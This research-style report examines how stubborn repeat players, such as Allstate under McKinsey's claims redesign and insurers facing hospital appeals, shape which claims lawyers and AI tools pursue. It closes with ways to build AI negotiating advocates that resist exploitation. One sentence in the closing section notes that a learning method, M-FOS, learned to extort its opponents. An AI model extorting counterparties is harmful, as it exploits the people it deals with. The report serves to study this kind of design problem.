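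Texas lawyers also changed their behaviour when one type of case began to pay less. In 2003 the state limited damages for pain and other non-financial harm in medical cases to $250,000. One specialist told Daniels and Martin that these cases still cost as much to bring, so many no longer made financial sense. Some lawyers began filing cases in other states. They were responding to a legal limit rather than a stubborn opponent, but their response was similar to that of the doctors who turned away Medicaid patients when billing problems raised their costs.

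Screening does not exclude everyone with little money. Using data from New York City, Helland and Klerman (2024) found that people from poor areas made claims, sued and recovered money for injuries and property damage at higher rates than people from richer areas. Their result is about who gets a lawyer, not which opponents lawyers are willing to face.

### Allstate and the minor car accident

In the early 1990s Allstate, one of the largest US car insurers, hired the consultancy McKinsey to help redesign its claims handling. Allstate fought for years to keep McKinsey's presentations private, then published many of them in 2008. Consumer Watchdog's *Allstate Finally Releases Claims-Handling Documents, But Keeps Some Under Wraps* describes slides that presented claims as a zero-sum game and the strategy as "exploiting the economics of the practice of law".

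McKinsey advised Allstate to contact injured people early, build rapport, and quickly offer what it considered a fair settlement, which would make them less likely to hire a lawyer. Allstate would sort the claims of people who did hire one into those to settle and those to take to trial. It sent claimants a leaflet called "Do I Need an Attorney?", which pointed out that lawyers usually take 25% to 40% of a settlement. ABC News' *States Probe Allstate Insurance* (2000) called this a calculated effort to make claimants less likely to hire lawyers. Cleveland Scene reported that officials or bar committees in at least ten states had taken action over the mailings. It also reported that, according to a 1995 training manual, claimants with lawyers received two to three times as much as those without. Lawyers choose the larger claims, so this comparison exaggerates how much they add, but it helps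 explain why Allstate wanted to deal with people directly.

The manual singled out accidents that caused whiplash or sprains but less than $1,000 of damage to the car. If the injured person had hired a lawyer, staff were to investigate rigorously and negotiate hard. A program called Colossus estimated what each injury was worth by comparing it with past claims, and lawyers complained that Allstate would not move far from its estimates. Around 1999, Allstate stopped sending its claims staff to the pretrial meetings in Cleveland where such cases often settled.

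Some of these fights cost more than they could save. Judge Richard McMonagle recalled a case in which Allstate offered $600 or $700, although its defence lawyer alone would cost a couple of thousand dollars. The jury awarded $400 or $500. Allstate would have saved money by adding $1,000 to its offer, so the trial made financial sense only as a deterrent.

There is some direct evidence that lawyers responded by declining cases. Todd Rosenberg, a lawyer near Cleveland, told Cleveland Scene that it was hard to justify spending several thousand dollars to try a claim worth $5,000 or $10,000. He said large firms like his generally avoided such cases and referred them to other firms. According to a 2007 CNN report, a former Allstate attorney said in an affidavit that the strategy was to make fighting Allstate so costly and slow "that lawyers would start refusing to help clients".

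Texas lawyers interviewed by Daniels and Martin described a similar change. One in Fort Worth no longer took rear-end collisions with minor damage and soft-tissue injuries, because insurers had begun to offer only $500 or $1,000. One in Houston could no longer afford to handle minor accidents, which had made up almost a third of the market. But both also blamed juries for becoming less generous, and neither singled out Allstate. These are lawyers' accounts of their own decisions, and nobody counted the claims they declined. They also describe avoiding a type of claim more than a named company.

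*The “Good Hands” Company or a Leader in Anti-Consumer Practices?* (Hunter, 2007), a critical report for the Consumer Federation of America, used Allstate's own figures to show that its average payment for an injury fell by 21% between 1993 and 1996. The industry's average fell by 6% over the same period. By 2006, Allstate was paying about 2% less than in 1993, while the industry was paying 17% more. According to an internal document reported by Consumer Watchdog, the savings on injury claims in 1995 were $200 million to $300 million.

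Allstate's defenders say the savings came from ending overpayment. Doug Carpenter, a former vice president, argued that insurers used to pay more than claims were worth just to settle them, and that customers paid for this through their premiums. He said people who took Allstate to court generally failed to get more than its valuation, and McMonagle agreed the valuations were fairly accurate. An Allstate spokesman said the McKinsey slides contained many undeveloped ideas and were not claims manuals.

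Trial results don't fully support either side. One man with about $3,800 in medical bills refused Allstate's final offer of $5,000 and won $80,000, while a hairstylist who turned down $9,000 won only $7,500. In a count that Cleveland Scene commissioned, claimants beat Allstate's final offer in 59 of 94 car-accident trials in one county over five years. The count probably overstates their success, because their lawyers were more likely to report results. A claimant who beats an offer by $1,000 can still end up worse off after paying for the trial.

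It is therefore hard to say how much of the saving came from bad faith and how much from resisting inflated claims. The distinction matters less for the question of avoidance, because a lawyer deciding whether to spend $5,000 on a $7,000 claim faces the same calculation whether the insurer is right or wrong. Insurance Business' *Homeowner drags Allstate's McKinsey claims program back into court* (2026) reports on a New Mexico man who sued in May 2026, alleging that the programme led Allstate to deny his claims for hail damage. No court has ruled on the allegation.

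### Repeat players

Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) explained much of Allstate's advantage two decades before the redesign. Galanter distinguished repeat players, such as insurers, from one-shotters, such as people injured in a single accident. A repeat player knows what usually happens in court, has specialists available, and can accept a loss in one case for the sake of the others. It can also settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those likely to set a good one, while a one-shotter usually just needs the money.

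Their reputations also make their refusals more believable, as in the bargaining models. A claimant who threatens to go to trial over $5,000 has no such reputation, and the insurer knows what the trial would cost.

Lawyers who handle injury claims are repeat players too, and could use their own reputations on their clients' behalf. But the client decides whether to accept a settlement. If an insurer offers one client a decent sum, the lawyer cannot properly refuse it to get better offers for the next ten clients. Nobody places that limit on Allstate, which can take any claim to trial for the sake of the others. (Its own customers may suffer for it. The driver in the $80,000 case was insured for less than the award and owed the injured man more than $15,000.)

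### Learning from an opponent's chosen cases

Human lawyers also study past results. In 2000, 62% of the Texas lawyers surveyed by Daniels and Martin subscribed to a service that reported local jury verdicts. They used the reports to estimate what cases were worth, and insurers brought the reports to negotiations to justify low offers. However, few disputes reach a jury, and those that do are unusual.

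Lucian Bebchuk's 1984 model shows how private information affects which cases go to trial. Suppose a claimant is suing for $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. Only the defendant knows the claimant's chance of winning, which is equally likely to be anything from 20% to 80%. The claimant makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. A defendant with probability p of losing expects a trial to cost $100,000p + $10,000, and will pay any demand up to that amount.

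The claimant could avoid trial by asking for $30,000, which every defendant would pay. Her best demand is $70,000. Defendants who are at least 60% likely to lose will pay it, and the other two thirds will go to trial, where she wins 40% of the time. She would win half the time if every case went to trial, but the defendants with the weakest cases have already settled. She expects about $43,300 after costs, so an advocate that insisted on settling every case would leave her more than $13,000 worse off on average.

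George Priest and Benjamin Klein, also writing in 1984, explained why trials are a poor sample of disputes even if neither side has secret information. In their model, both sides estimate the claimant's chance of winning, and each makes some error. If we leave out the cost of settling, they go to trial only when

(P₁ − P₂)J > C₁ + C₂,

where P₁ and P₂ are the claimant's and defendant's estimates of that chance, J is the award, and C₁ and C₂ are the costs of a trial to each side. With $50,000 at stake and costs of $5,000 each, the claimant has to be more optimistic than the defendant by over 20 percentage points. Such disagreement is unlikely in a one-sided case, so most trials involve close ones. If both sides have the same amount at stake, the claimants' win rate approaches 50% as the estimates become more accurate, regardless of how many of the original claims were good. An insurer that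 wrongly refused a tenth of claims and one that wrongly refused half could each lose about half of their trials.

Claimants win a smaller share of trials when the defendant has more to lose than they do. A company that fears a defeat will encourage further claims has a reason to settle the cases it might lose and try the rest. Suppose 60 of 100 claims against an insurer are valid, and the insurer settles 50 of the valid ones and tries the other 50 claims. If the juries decide correctly, claimants win 10 of the 50 trials. A success predictor trained only on verdicts would estimate that this insurer loses 20% of the time, and might advise against the next valid claim, even though the insurer would probably have settled it.

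McKinsey wrote in a slide for Allstate that "market values can be shaped through strategic selection of cases" to take to trial. An insurer's internal estimates can also depend on which cases it counts. Critics of Colossus say that insurers may remove unusual settlements from its database, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Former Allstate claims manager offers insight into computerized auto injury payouts*.

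### Weak claims and patent suits

Refusing to settle can also protect a defendant from meritless claims. David Rosenberg and Steven Shavell showed in 1985 how such claims can make money. Suppose a plaintiff can file a meritless lawsuit for $500. If the defendant ignores it, the court will enter judgment for the plaintiff, and defending it would cost $5,000. The defendant will pay up to $5,000 to end the suit, so it is worth filing even if the plaintiff would drop it as soon as the defendant contested it.

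Here the default outcome favours the plaintiff, whereas an uncontested insurance denial favours the insurer. A defendant that would lose money by fighting one such suit might still fight it to deter others, which is the more defensible version of Allstate's policy. A lawyer who drops a weak claim because the insurer will fight it does what courts and other customers would want.

The strongest evidence that plaintiffs choose their opponents comes from patent assertion entities, which are companies that own patents and make money by suing or threatening to sue. In *Patent Trolls* (2019), Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Scott Kominers found that these entities were more likely to sue companies with a lot of cash, including cash from business unrelated to the patent. It made little difference how similar the target's own patents were to the entity's. The entities also tended to sue companies that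 were busy with other kinds of lawsuits or seemed likely to settle.

These plaintiffs keep what they win, represent no injured client, and can choose among many possible defendants. Under those conditions, a company's readiness to fight seems to offer it some protection. But the study covers only lawsuits, so it leaves out companies that paid after a threatening letter. And a patent owner that avoids a company that would fight can sue another one over the same patent, an option that injured people rarely have.

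### Lawyers who choose to fight

A law firm can profit from a reputation for going to trial, even if the trials lose money. Daniels and Martin interviewed a lawyer at a Texas firm that advertised heavily on television and had rarely tried cases. Insurers knew the firm rarely went to trial, and the lawyer thought this hurt it in negotiations. The owner therefore had the staff start taking cases to trial, and liked seeing the firm's name in the verdict reports that insurers read.

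Suppose a firm takes ten cases to trial and loses $5,000 on each. If insurers then add $500 to their offers in 300 later cases, the firm's third of the extra money covers its $50,000 loss, and its clients gain $100,000. A small firm with 30 cases a year would need ten years to get the same return. This may help explain why lawyers refer difficult cases to one another. In the 2006 Texas survey, malpractice specialists got 58% of their cases from other lawyers. If one firm avoids an opponent, the client may still find another that does not, though a $5,000 claim may involve too little money to pay any lawyer.

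Allstate's policy also provoked some organised resistance. Nearly 800 lawyers attended seminars in four Ohio cities on how to fight the company. James Peterson, a West Virginia lawyer who spoke at one of them, said his firm's clients ended up with two to five times what Allstate had first offered, even after fees. Peterson was describing his own success, but his account suggests that some claims other firms avoided were worth bringing.

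Outside investors can make the threat of a trial more believable. Abramowicz and Alper (2013), in *Screening Legal Claims*, note that a defendant may offer more if it knows the plaintiff doesn't have to worry about the cost of a trial. They also warn that unregulated funding might produce more nuisance claims. As in the reputational models of bargaining with a court, a party's willingness to sue improves the offer it receives only if the other side believes it will sue.

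Very small claims need a different solution, the class action, in which one lawsuit covers everyone with the same complaint. In a 2004 decision about a class action, Judge Richard Posner wrote that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". A million such claims are worth $30 million, enough to pay for years of litigation, so the company can no longer rely on each customer giving up. But class actions work best when everyone has much the same complaint, such as an unlawful fee, and injuries from car accidents differ too much. Companies can also often prevent class actions by requiring customers to use individual arbitration, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2011. Peterson tried to bring a nationwide class action over Allstate's mailings, but an Illinois court refused to include people from other states.

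Combining claims has worked against some very stubborn defendants. The Texas Lawbook reports that tobacco companies faced more than 400 lawsuits before the mid-1990s and never lost or settled one. Then states sued to recover what they had spent treating smokers, and their lawyers uncovered thousands of damaging internal documents. By the end of 1998 the companies had settled with every state and agreed to pay 46 of them about $206 billion over 25 years. A lawyer who judged the states' chances from the earlier cases would have advised them not to sue.

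Insurers may also become less stubborn when losing costs them more. Texas drivers can buy cover for accidents caused by uninsured motorists. According to an article for lawyers from UT Law CLE, most disputes over this cover used to settle without a trial, because an insurer that lost might also have to pay the claimant's legal fees. After a court decision at the end of 2006, many insurers concluded that they no longer had to negotiate in good faith. In a 2021 case against Allstate, the Texas Supreme Court again allowed claimants to recover their fees, and the article predicts that insurers will go back to settling.

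## Do AI tools for insurance appeals drop the insurers that resist?

American hospitals have to decide which denied claims are worth appealing, much as lawyers decide which small injury cases are worth taking, and some hospitals now use software to help. Software that ranks denials by how much the hospital is likely to recover will tend to put those from the most stubborn insurers near the bottom. It is unclear whether this has led hospitals to stop appealing those denials, because nobody appears to have published appeal rates by insurer from before and after a hospital adopted such a tool. Insurers may be making similar predictions about hospitals, but the best evidence for this is a few internal emails from 2022 and 2023. There is less reason for tools that write appeals for patients to be designed to select cases this way.

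### How hospitals rank denied claims

A hospital spends an average of $57.23 pursuing a denial from start to finish, and closer to $150 if a nurse or doctor has to review the case, according to *The First-In, First-Out Era of Denial Appeals Is Ending* (Harbert, 2026). Harbert works for Revecore, which helps hospitals collect from insurers. At the average cost, appealing a $500 denial makes financial sense only if the hospital has at least an 11% chance of winning, or about 30% if a nurse or doctor has to review the case.

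Aspirion describes six ways to order this work. The simplest takes denials as they arrive, and the next sorts them by amount and age. The third and fourth rank them by predicted chance of winning or by expected value. The fifth also sends each denial to the staff who have done best with that insurer or type of denial, and the sixth re-scores it after every step. The model's inputs include the insurer, the codes for the diagnosis, procedure and denial reason, and the age and size of the bill.

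Sending a stubborn insurer's denials to the staff who are best at overturning them would make refusing less profitable. But re-scoring an appeal as it proceeds could lead a hospital to give up halfway. If an insurer rejects nearly every first appeal, the score will probably fall after each rejection, even if an outside reviewer would have sided with the hospital.

Independent accounts are less specific. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) and PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) describe hospitals using AI to document visits, code bills and submit requests for prior authorization. None of the academic models described earlier predicts appeal results for individual insurers, so the details of such scoring come mainly from companies that sell the service.

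Ranking by likely recovery seems to be common, with or without AI. When Harbert polled hospital billing managers at a webinar, 48% said they already did it and 10% said they still worked strictly in order of arrival, though people who attend a vendor's webinar on the subject may not be typical. In a survey reported by AJMC (2025), only 14% of healthcare providers used AI in their claims work.

Phil Rooney, who leads denial prevention at Johns Hopkins Health System, raised the main drawback at the same webinar. Appealing a denial with a 2% chance of success makes no financial sense on its own, but if the hospital lets it go, the insurer learns that it can safely keep issuing denials of that type. A hospital that appealed 1,000 such denials of $500 each would lose about $47,000, and would recover the loss only if the insurer responded by paying about 95 later claims that it would otherwise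 have denied. According to Harbert, nobody at the webinar had a formula for deciding when that was worth trying.

### Do insurers predict who will appeal?

In a June 2026 opinion piece for MedCity News, *When AI Becomes a Payer Advantage, Hospitals Cannot Afford to Stay Reactive*, Paul Havey argued that insurers already exploit hospitals' decisions about which claims to pursue. He wrote that insurers can see which types of denial hospitals rarely appeal and which underpayments are too small for hospitals to check. According to Havey, insurers then give claims "denial risk scores" based on clinical and administrative criteria and on how likely the hospital is to appeal.

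Havey gave no source for the scores. Harbert makes a similar claim, but Havey is also an executive at Revecore, so this is not independent support. KFF cites a survey in which 84% of 93 insurers said they used AI or machine learning, but for a wide range of tasks. Cotiviti's *The practical landscape of AI in payment integrity and VBP* lists choosing which claims to review among the most common uses of AI by its health-plan customers, but an insurer could do that without predicting appeals.

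Better evidence comes from an October 2024 report by the staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss AI for decisions about care after a hospital stay. One wrote that they had discussed how to "identify cases which may result in an appeal (using appeal data)" and act on them earlier. Notes from a second meeting, in January 2023, ended with the questions of whether machine learning could flag such cases and what the company could do during its review to change the outcome of the appeal.

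The emails can be read innocently, because the group's stated aim was to make the correct decision early and avoid appeals that the company would lose, partly by collecting better medical information at the start. The Subcommittee's staff suspected that UnitedHealthcare wanted to correct the denials that people were likely to appeal, rather than wrongful denials in general. That would not help patients who were unlikely to appeal. The emails show that employees discussed the idea, but not that the company built or used such a tool.

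The same report describes a CVS model that predicted whether the company would approve a request, so that software could automatically approve the requests most likely to be approved. CVS trained the model on past requests and tested two settings on nearly half a million requests from Medicare Advantage members. Under the stricter setting, 1.5% of the automatic approvals were for requests that staff would have denied, and CVS expected to save about $3.6 million. Under the looser setting, the figure was 2.1%, and CVS expected to lose more than $400,000. The model did not predict appeals, but if its training data included a wrongful denial that nobody had appealed, the model would presumably have treated that denial as correct.

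An insurer that cared only about money would not always need an appeal score. If a contested denial costs less than paying the claim, the insurer saves money by denying whether or not the hospital appeals. The score becomes useful when a contested denial costs more than paying. Suppose that wrongly denying a $500 claim costs the insurer $1,000 if the hospital contests it, including the eventual payment, staff time and penalties. One hospital contests 90% of such denials and another contests 30%. If the insurer can't tell them apart and they send equal numbers of claims, a denial costs it $600 on average, so it would save money by paying. With a score for each hospital, it would pay the first and deny the second, where a denial costs $300 on average.

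If hospitals and insurers both used such tools, each side's software would train on the other side's behavior. A hospital's software might predict that an insurer will rarely reverse a certain type of denial and move those denials down the list. The insurer's software would then predict that the hospital will rarely appeal them, and the insurer would issue more. Both predictions would be accurate, and neither side would need to plan the result. But if a hospital reliably appealed a type of denial, the insurer could learn to pay those claims.

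Vendors disagree about whether hospitals or insurers are ahead. Havey, which sells to hospitals, says that hospitals are falling behind, while Machinify, which sells to insurers, says that hospitals are using AI to improve their appeal strategies faster than most insurers can adapt their payment checks.

### How often people appeal, and how often they win

Most of the figures in the table come from KFF's analyses of federal data and insurers' published reports, including *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The nursing-facility figures come from a June 2026 report by the inspector general of the US health department, as summarised by PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in long-term care.

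| Type of plan and decision | Period | Denials appealed | Appeals that reversed the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, admission to a skilled nursing facility | June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, large insurers, non-urgent requests | 2025 | Not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, large insurers, non-urgent requests | 2025 | Not published | 47% |
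| Federal marketplace, large insurers, non-urgent requests | 2025 | Not published | 43% |
| Federal marketplace, claims after treatment | 2024 | Under 1% | 34% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization | 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |

The 2025 Medicare Advantage figure covers only the six largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so the fall from 80.7% to 67% may not be a trend. The difference between types of plan may partly reflect outside review, which is automatic only in Medicare Advantage. KFF reports that the inspector general suggested automatic review gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to check their denials carefully at the first appeal.

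An insurer that denies a lot does not necessarily resist appeals. In 2024 UnitedHealth Group denied a larger share of Medicare Advantage requests than any other large insurer. Yet UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility denials that people appealed, according to an inspector general's finding that two senators cite in a letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). A tool trained on outcomes should give those denials top priority. Such a tool would seriously threaten an insurer that counts on people not to appeal.

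Avoidance is more likely with insurers that rarely reverse denials. For denied admissions to rehabilitation hospitals, reversal rates ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*. Even at 14%, a $150 appeal over a $10,000 stay would be worth bringing, but the same appeal over a $500 bill would lose $80 on average. Hospitals that rank appeals by expected value are therefore most likely to drop a stubborn insurer's small denials.

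People do not currently seem to choose which denials to appeal mainly by the odds of success. KFF found that Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials, a higher share than any other large insurer, but people appealed a smaller share of its denials than of CVS's. Kaiser had both the lowest share of denials appealed and the lowest reversal rate, at 51.0%, which would fit with people avoiding insurers that resist. But Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may have other reasons not to appeal.

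Surveys suggest that patients appeal more often than the marketplace records show. In the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* (June 2026), about half of the privately insured adults who reported a denial in their household said they had challenged it. They were recalling denials of care that a doctor had recommended, whereas the marketplace records also include denials for duplicate bills and missing paperwork. Of those who challenged a denial of prior authorization, 30% got approval for the original care and another 25% for something different. Of those who challenged a denied bill, 33% got it reduced or cancelled. Many of the people who did not appeal thought it would make no difference, so low expectations deter some appeals even when no software is involved.

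### Tools that write appeals for patients

Tools for patients draft appeal letters from the patient's records, the plan's documents and clinical guidelines. Some charge a fee and others are free. These tools don't need to rank insurers, because a patient usually has only one denial to appeal and generating another letter costs very little. However, an estimate of poor odds could still discourage a patient from appealing.

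This may change as the companies look for other customers. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*, an early investor in Claimable said selling only to patients does not work at scale. Claimable has been negotiating with hospital systems and drugmakers to appeal on patients' behalf, and has signed deals with four drugmakers.

A drugmaker has more reason than a patient to fight a stubborn insurer. If the insurer changes its policy on a drug, the manufacturer gains from every later prescription, so it captures much of the benefit of deterring future denials, which a single patient would ignore. Claimable also helped patients appeal after CVS Health denied them the weight-loss drug Zepbound. Those patients were seeking a class action against the company, and Claimable took on their appeals rather than avoiding a company that resisted. But drugmakers will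 pay for appeals only over their own products, so a patient who needs physical therapy may have no sponsor.

### The dispute over AI billing

Insurers say they have good reason to refuse more bills because hospitals are using AI to overbill. In March, HFMA (2026) reported an estimate by Blue Health Intelligence, which analyses data for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, that AI-enabled coding had added $2.3 billion to spending over about three years. Of this, $663 million was for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* looks at plans with about 62 million members, where inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and attributes roughly a fifth of that rise to coding.

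The Association's main example is anaemia after childbirth. Some hospitals began recording it much more often, but their use of blood transfusions did not rise significantly. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that a second study, in September, put the cost of AI-assisted billing at $942 million over two years.

Hospitals and their vendors dispute the cause of the rise. Vendors told LaPointe that their tools correct years of incomplete records. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) calls the accusations unsubstantiated and says they ignore other reasons for the rise. It also says insurers use the accusations as a pretext to cut payments, which forces hospitals to appeal. Digital Health Insights judged that the March study suggested a link but was not definitive. More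 diagnoses without more treatment could mean that bills are inflated or that doctors used to leave mild cases out of the record.

Insurers and hospitals both expect AI to save them money. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*, citing Reuters, reports projected 2026 savings of nearly $1 billion at UnitedHealth and about $400 million at the hospital company HCA.

The dispute also makes a hospital's record of lost appeals harder to interpret. If some of the hospital's bills are inflated, an insurer is right to keep rejecting them on appeal. A scoring model trained on the results would associate that insurer with failed appeals, and might give the hospital's honest bills lower scores too.

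### What the rules cover

Congress had not passed significant legislation on AI in healthcare by late May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Medicare Advantage insurers may not use an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances to decide whether care is medically necessary, and a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. Medicaid managed care plans must have a person with suitable expertise make any denial. Employers' plans must give members a "full and fair" review, but KFF notes that the government has not explained what this means for AI.

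States have gone further. Digital Health Insights reports that KFF counted nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions as of April 2026. In 2025, four states passed bills to stop insurers from using AI to deny care as medically unnecessary or to refuse prior authorization, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona, for example, requires a healthcare provider to review the case independently before a denial. Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect the systems. These laws mostly do not protect people in health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most workers with employer insurance.

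The Trump administration wants Congress to override many state AI laws and issued an executive order against them in December 2025. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot override state laws by itself.

These rules would not necessarily prevent insurers from using appeal scores. If a state requires decisions to rest on the patient's clinical history, an insurer could hardly deny a request because the patient seemed unlikely to appeal. But it might still comply if it used the score earlier, to choose which requests to send to a human reviewer. The state laws also focus on medical necessity, which accounted for only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for in-network marketplace denials in 2024, while administrative problems accounted for 25%. The laws do not regulate which denials a hospital chooses to appeal.

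### What a before-and-after study would need

Aspirion reported only the overall success rate from its pilot, which does not show whether hospitals dropped difficult insurers. To find that out, researchers would need the insurer, service, amount and reason for every denial, including those nobody appealed.

Hospitals have much of this information, but insurers do not have to publish it. According to KFF, a rule proposed in 2026 would make insurers report the number of prior authorization appeals but not break it down by service. The government plans to require more detailed reports from Medicare Advantage insurers starting with the 2027 plan year. In their July 2026 letter, the senators asked UnitedHealthcare to name its AI tools and provide its yearly denials, appeals and reversals since 2023 for three types of facility. Even those figures would combine hospitals that use scoring software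 with hospitals that do not.

The study would therefore have to follow both hospitals that adopted a tool at known dates and similar hospitals that did not. If the share of a stubborn insurer's denials that hospitals appealed fell by 20 percentage points at hospitals with the tool and by 5 at those without it, the tool might account for the 15-point difference. Researchers would need more data to detect a smaller change. To distinguish a fall from 18% to 15% from chance, they would need roughly 2,400 denials from that insurer before adoption and another 2,400 after, and more if they also had to allow for changes at the comparison hospitals.

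The researchers would also have to check that the hospital was not simply dropping weak claims. The most reliable way would be to appeal a random sample of the low-scoring denials and see how many the insurer reversed. They could also track the insurer's new denials. If the insurer uses appeal histories as Havey says, it should start denying more claims for the same services at the hospitals that stopped appealing, but not at the others.

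## How could an advocate be built so that stubbornness does not pay?

Developers can make an advocate harder to exploit by changing how it learns, by writing some of its decisions into code, or by having it refuse some unfair offers at random. Each remedy has a drawback for clients. None of them is enough against an insurer that still saves money when every customer appeals. In that case, the law would have to make refusing claims more expensive.

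### Changing what the advocate learns from

Bergemann and colleagues suggest three fixes for a reward that scored a sensible walk-away the same as a deal at a loss. A developer could subtract points for any deal worse than the client's reservation price. It could train the model against a range of opponents, including earlier versions of the model. Or it could train the model in stages, teaching it to respect the reservation price before rewarding it for surplus. They have not tested any of these fixes.

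The penalty would stop an advocate from accepting a loss, but not from giving in. In the machine sale, a buyer with a limit of 100 who pays 95 still scores better than one who walks away. Liu and colleagues penalised bids over the budget, but stubbornness was still profitable for the seller facing their trained buyer. A developer could go further and train the buyer as if its limit were 85. The buyer would then refuse 95, but it would also lose every sale in which the seller's cost really was between 85 and 100.

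Adding stubborn opponents to the training could backfire. As long as the developer scores each sale separately, every seller that refuses to move further trains the buyer to pay 95. Training would have to include sellers that change their behaviour when stubbornness stops working, and credit the buyer for that change.

Suppose the buyer negotiates ten purchases in a row with the same seller, and the developer rewards the total. Paying 95 every time earns 50. If the buyer refuses three times and the seller then drops to 80, the remaining seven purchases earn 140. If the seller never moves and the buyer pays 95 from the fourth purchase on, the buyer earns 35. Refusing three times is therefore worthwhile if at least one seller in seven would give way, compared with one in four when each purchase is rewarded separately.

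However, three refusals would not deter a seller that knew the buyer's plan. That seller would make 245 by holding out through all ten sales, compared with 200 by selling at 80 each time. The buyer would have to refuse at least five times to make holding out less profitable than bargaining fairly.

Crediting results across cases has its own drawbacks. The developer gets one reward for every ten negotiations, so training takes longer, and the quality of the result is limited by the quality of the simulated sellers. A model that learns to influence its opponents may also learn to extort them, as M-FOS did with simpler learners.

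An easier option is to keep testing the opponents that the advocate has learned to avoid. A provider could appeal a random share of the denials that its model would drop, and pay for those appeals itself so that the sampled clients lose nothing. A small sample only lets the provider check whether an insurer has changed. A larger one can also make stubbornness less profitable, as happened in the demand game when the advocate went back to demanding 50 often enough.

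### Putting the price in code

A developer can also take the decision to concede away from the language model. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes software for freight brokers, who hire trucking companies (carriers) to move loads. A formula sets every offer. If the broker uses a language model, the model only puts the offers into words. The formula does not use the carrier's messages, so a carrier cannot raise the price by arguing.

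In round t of T, the broker offers

floor + (t/T)^(1/β) × (target − floor), where β = 3/s,

and s is the gap between the floor and the target as a percentage of the floor. A small gap gives a large β, and the broker concedes early because it has little to gain by waiting. With a floor of $2,000 and a target of $2,020, it has reached about $2,016 by round five of ten. With a target of $2,150 it has only reached about $2,027. If the target changes during the negotiation, the software moves to the point on the new curve that matches its last offer, so it never takes an offer back.

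Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on invented loads against five scripted types of carrier. The last column below is the deal rate multiplied by the carrier's share of the price range, which is what the carrier earns on average if its cost is at the bottom of the range.

| Carrier | Deal rate | Carrier's share when they agree | Carrier's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes steadily | 100% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
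| Mirrors the broker's concessions | 93% | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Waits until round seven, then concedes fast | 100% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Opens very high, drops once, then barely moves | 24% | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Hardly moves, and leaves if the broker stays low | 4% | 0.59 | 0.03 |

Outright stubbornness does badly against the formula, but waiting until late and then settling works better than any other strategy, because the broker's offers rise over time whatever the carrier does. Mirroring the carrier's concessions did not fix this. A broker that mirrored them, and occasionally made a concession of its own to break deadlocks, saved less against the waiting carrier than the formula did and closed 26% of deals with the most stubborn carrier.

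Nguyen and colleagues also let a language model with 20 billion parameters set prices by itself. It reached a deal with the most stubborn carrier 33% of the time, against 4% for the formula. Across all carriers, the model reached a deal 70% of the time and the formula 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. The formula saved more on the deals it made, 0.69 of the price range against 0.64. Nguyen and colleagues had instructed the model to concede more aggressively near the deadline and told it that losing a load cost more than paying slightly extra, so this was not a neutral test of how soft language models are.

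The formula loses some loads by holding firm, and a broker who must move the freight may not want to accept that. Nguyen and colleagues suggest learning a separate setting for each carrier from past results, but this could reward stubbornness again. When they raised the constant in the formula from 1 to 6, the deal rate with the most stubborn carrier rose from 1.8% to 9.4%, so a tuning program rewarded for closing deals would learn to concede faster to that carrier.

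### Refusing unfair offers just often enough

An advocate that always refuses unfair offers loses many deals, but always accepting them encourages counterparties to make more unfair offers. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a compromise. He imagines two players who would get 12 each by cooperating fully and 8 each by not cooperating at all. One of them offers a deal worth 14 to itself and 9 to the other. Taking 9 is better than getting 8, but a player known to take it would never be offered more. Yudkowsky would refuse this deal but accept one worth 11 to the proposer and 10 to himself, because the proposer would then get less than the 12 it could have had by being fair.

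When the only issue is how to divide a sum, an advocate can also make stubbornness unprofitable by randomly refusing unfair demands. A comment under *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* describes this as the typical method, in which a more unfair offer gives the proposer a lower expected return. Suppose there is 100 to divide and the advocate thinks 50 is fair. If the other side demands 70, the advocate accepts with a probability just below 50/70, say 70%. The other side then expects 49, slightly less than it would get by asking for 50. The advocate expects 21 instead of the 30 it would get by always accepting.

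| Demand | Probability that the advocate accepts | Demander expects | Advocate expects | Advocate would get by always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 82% | 49 | 33 | 40 |
| 70 | 70% | 49 | 21 | 30 |
| 80 | 61% | 49 | 12 | 20 |
| 90 | 54% | 49 | 5 | 10 |

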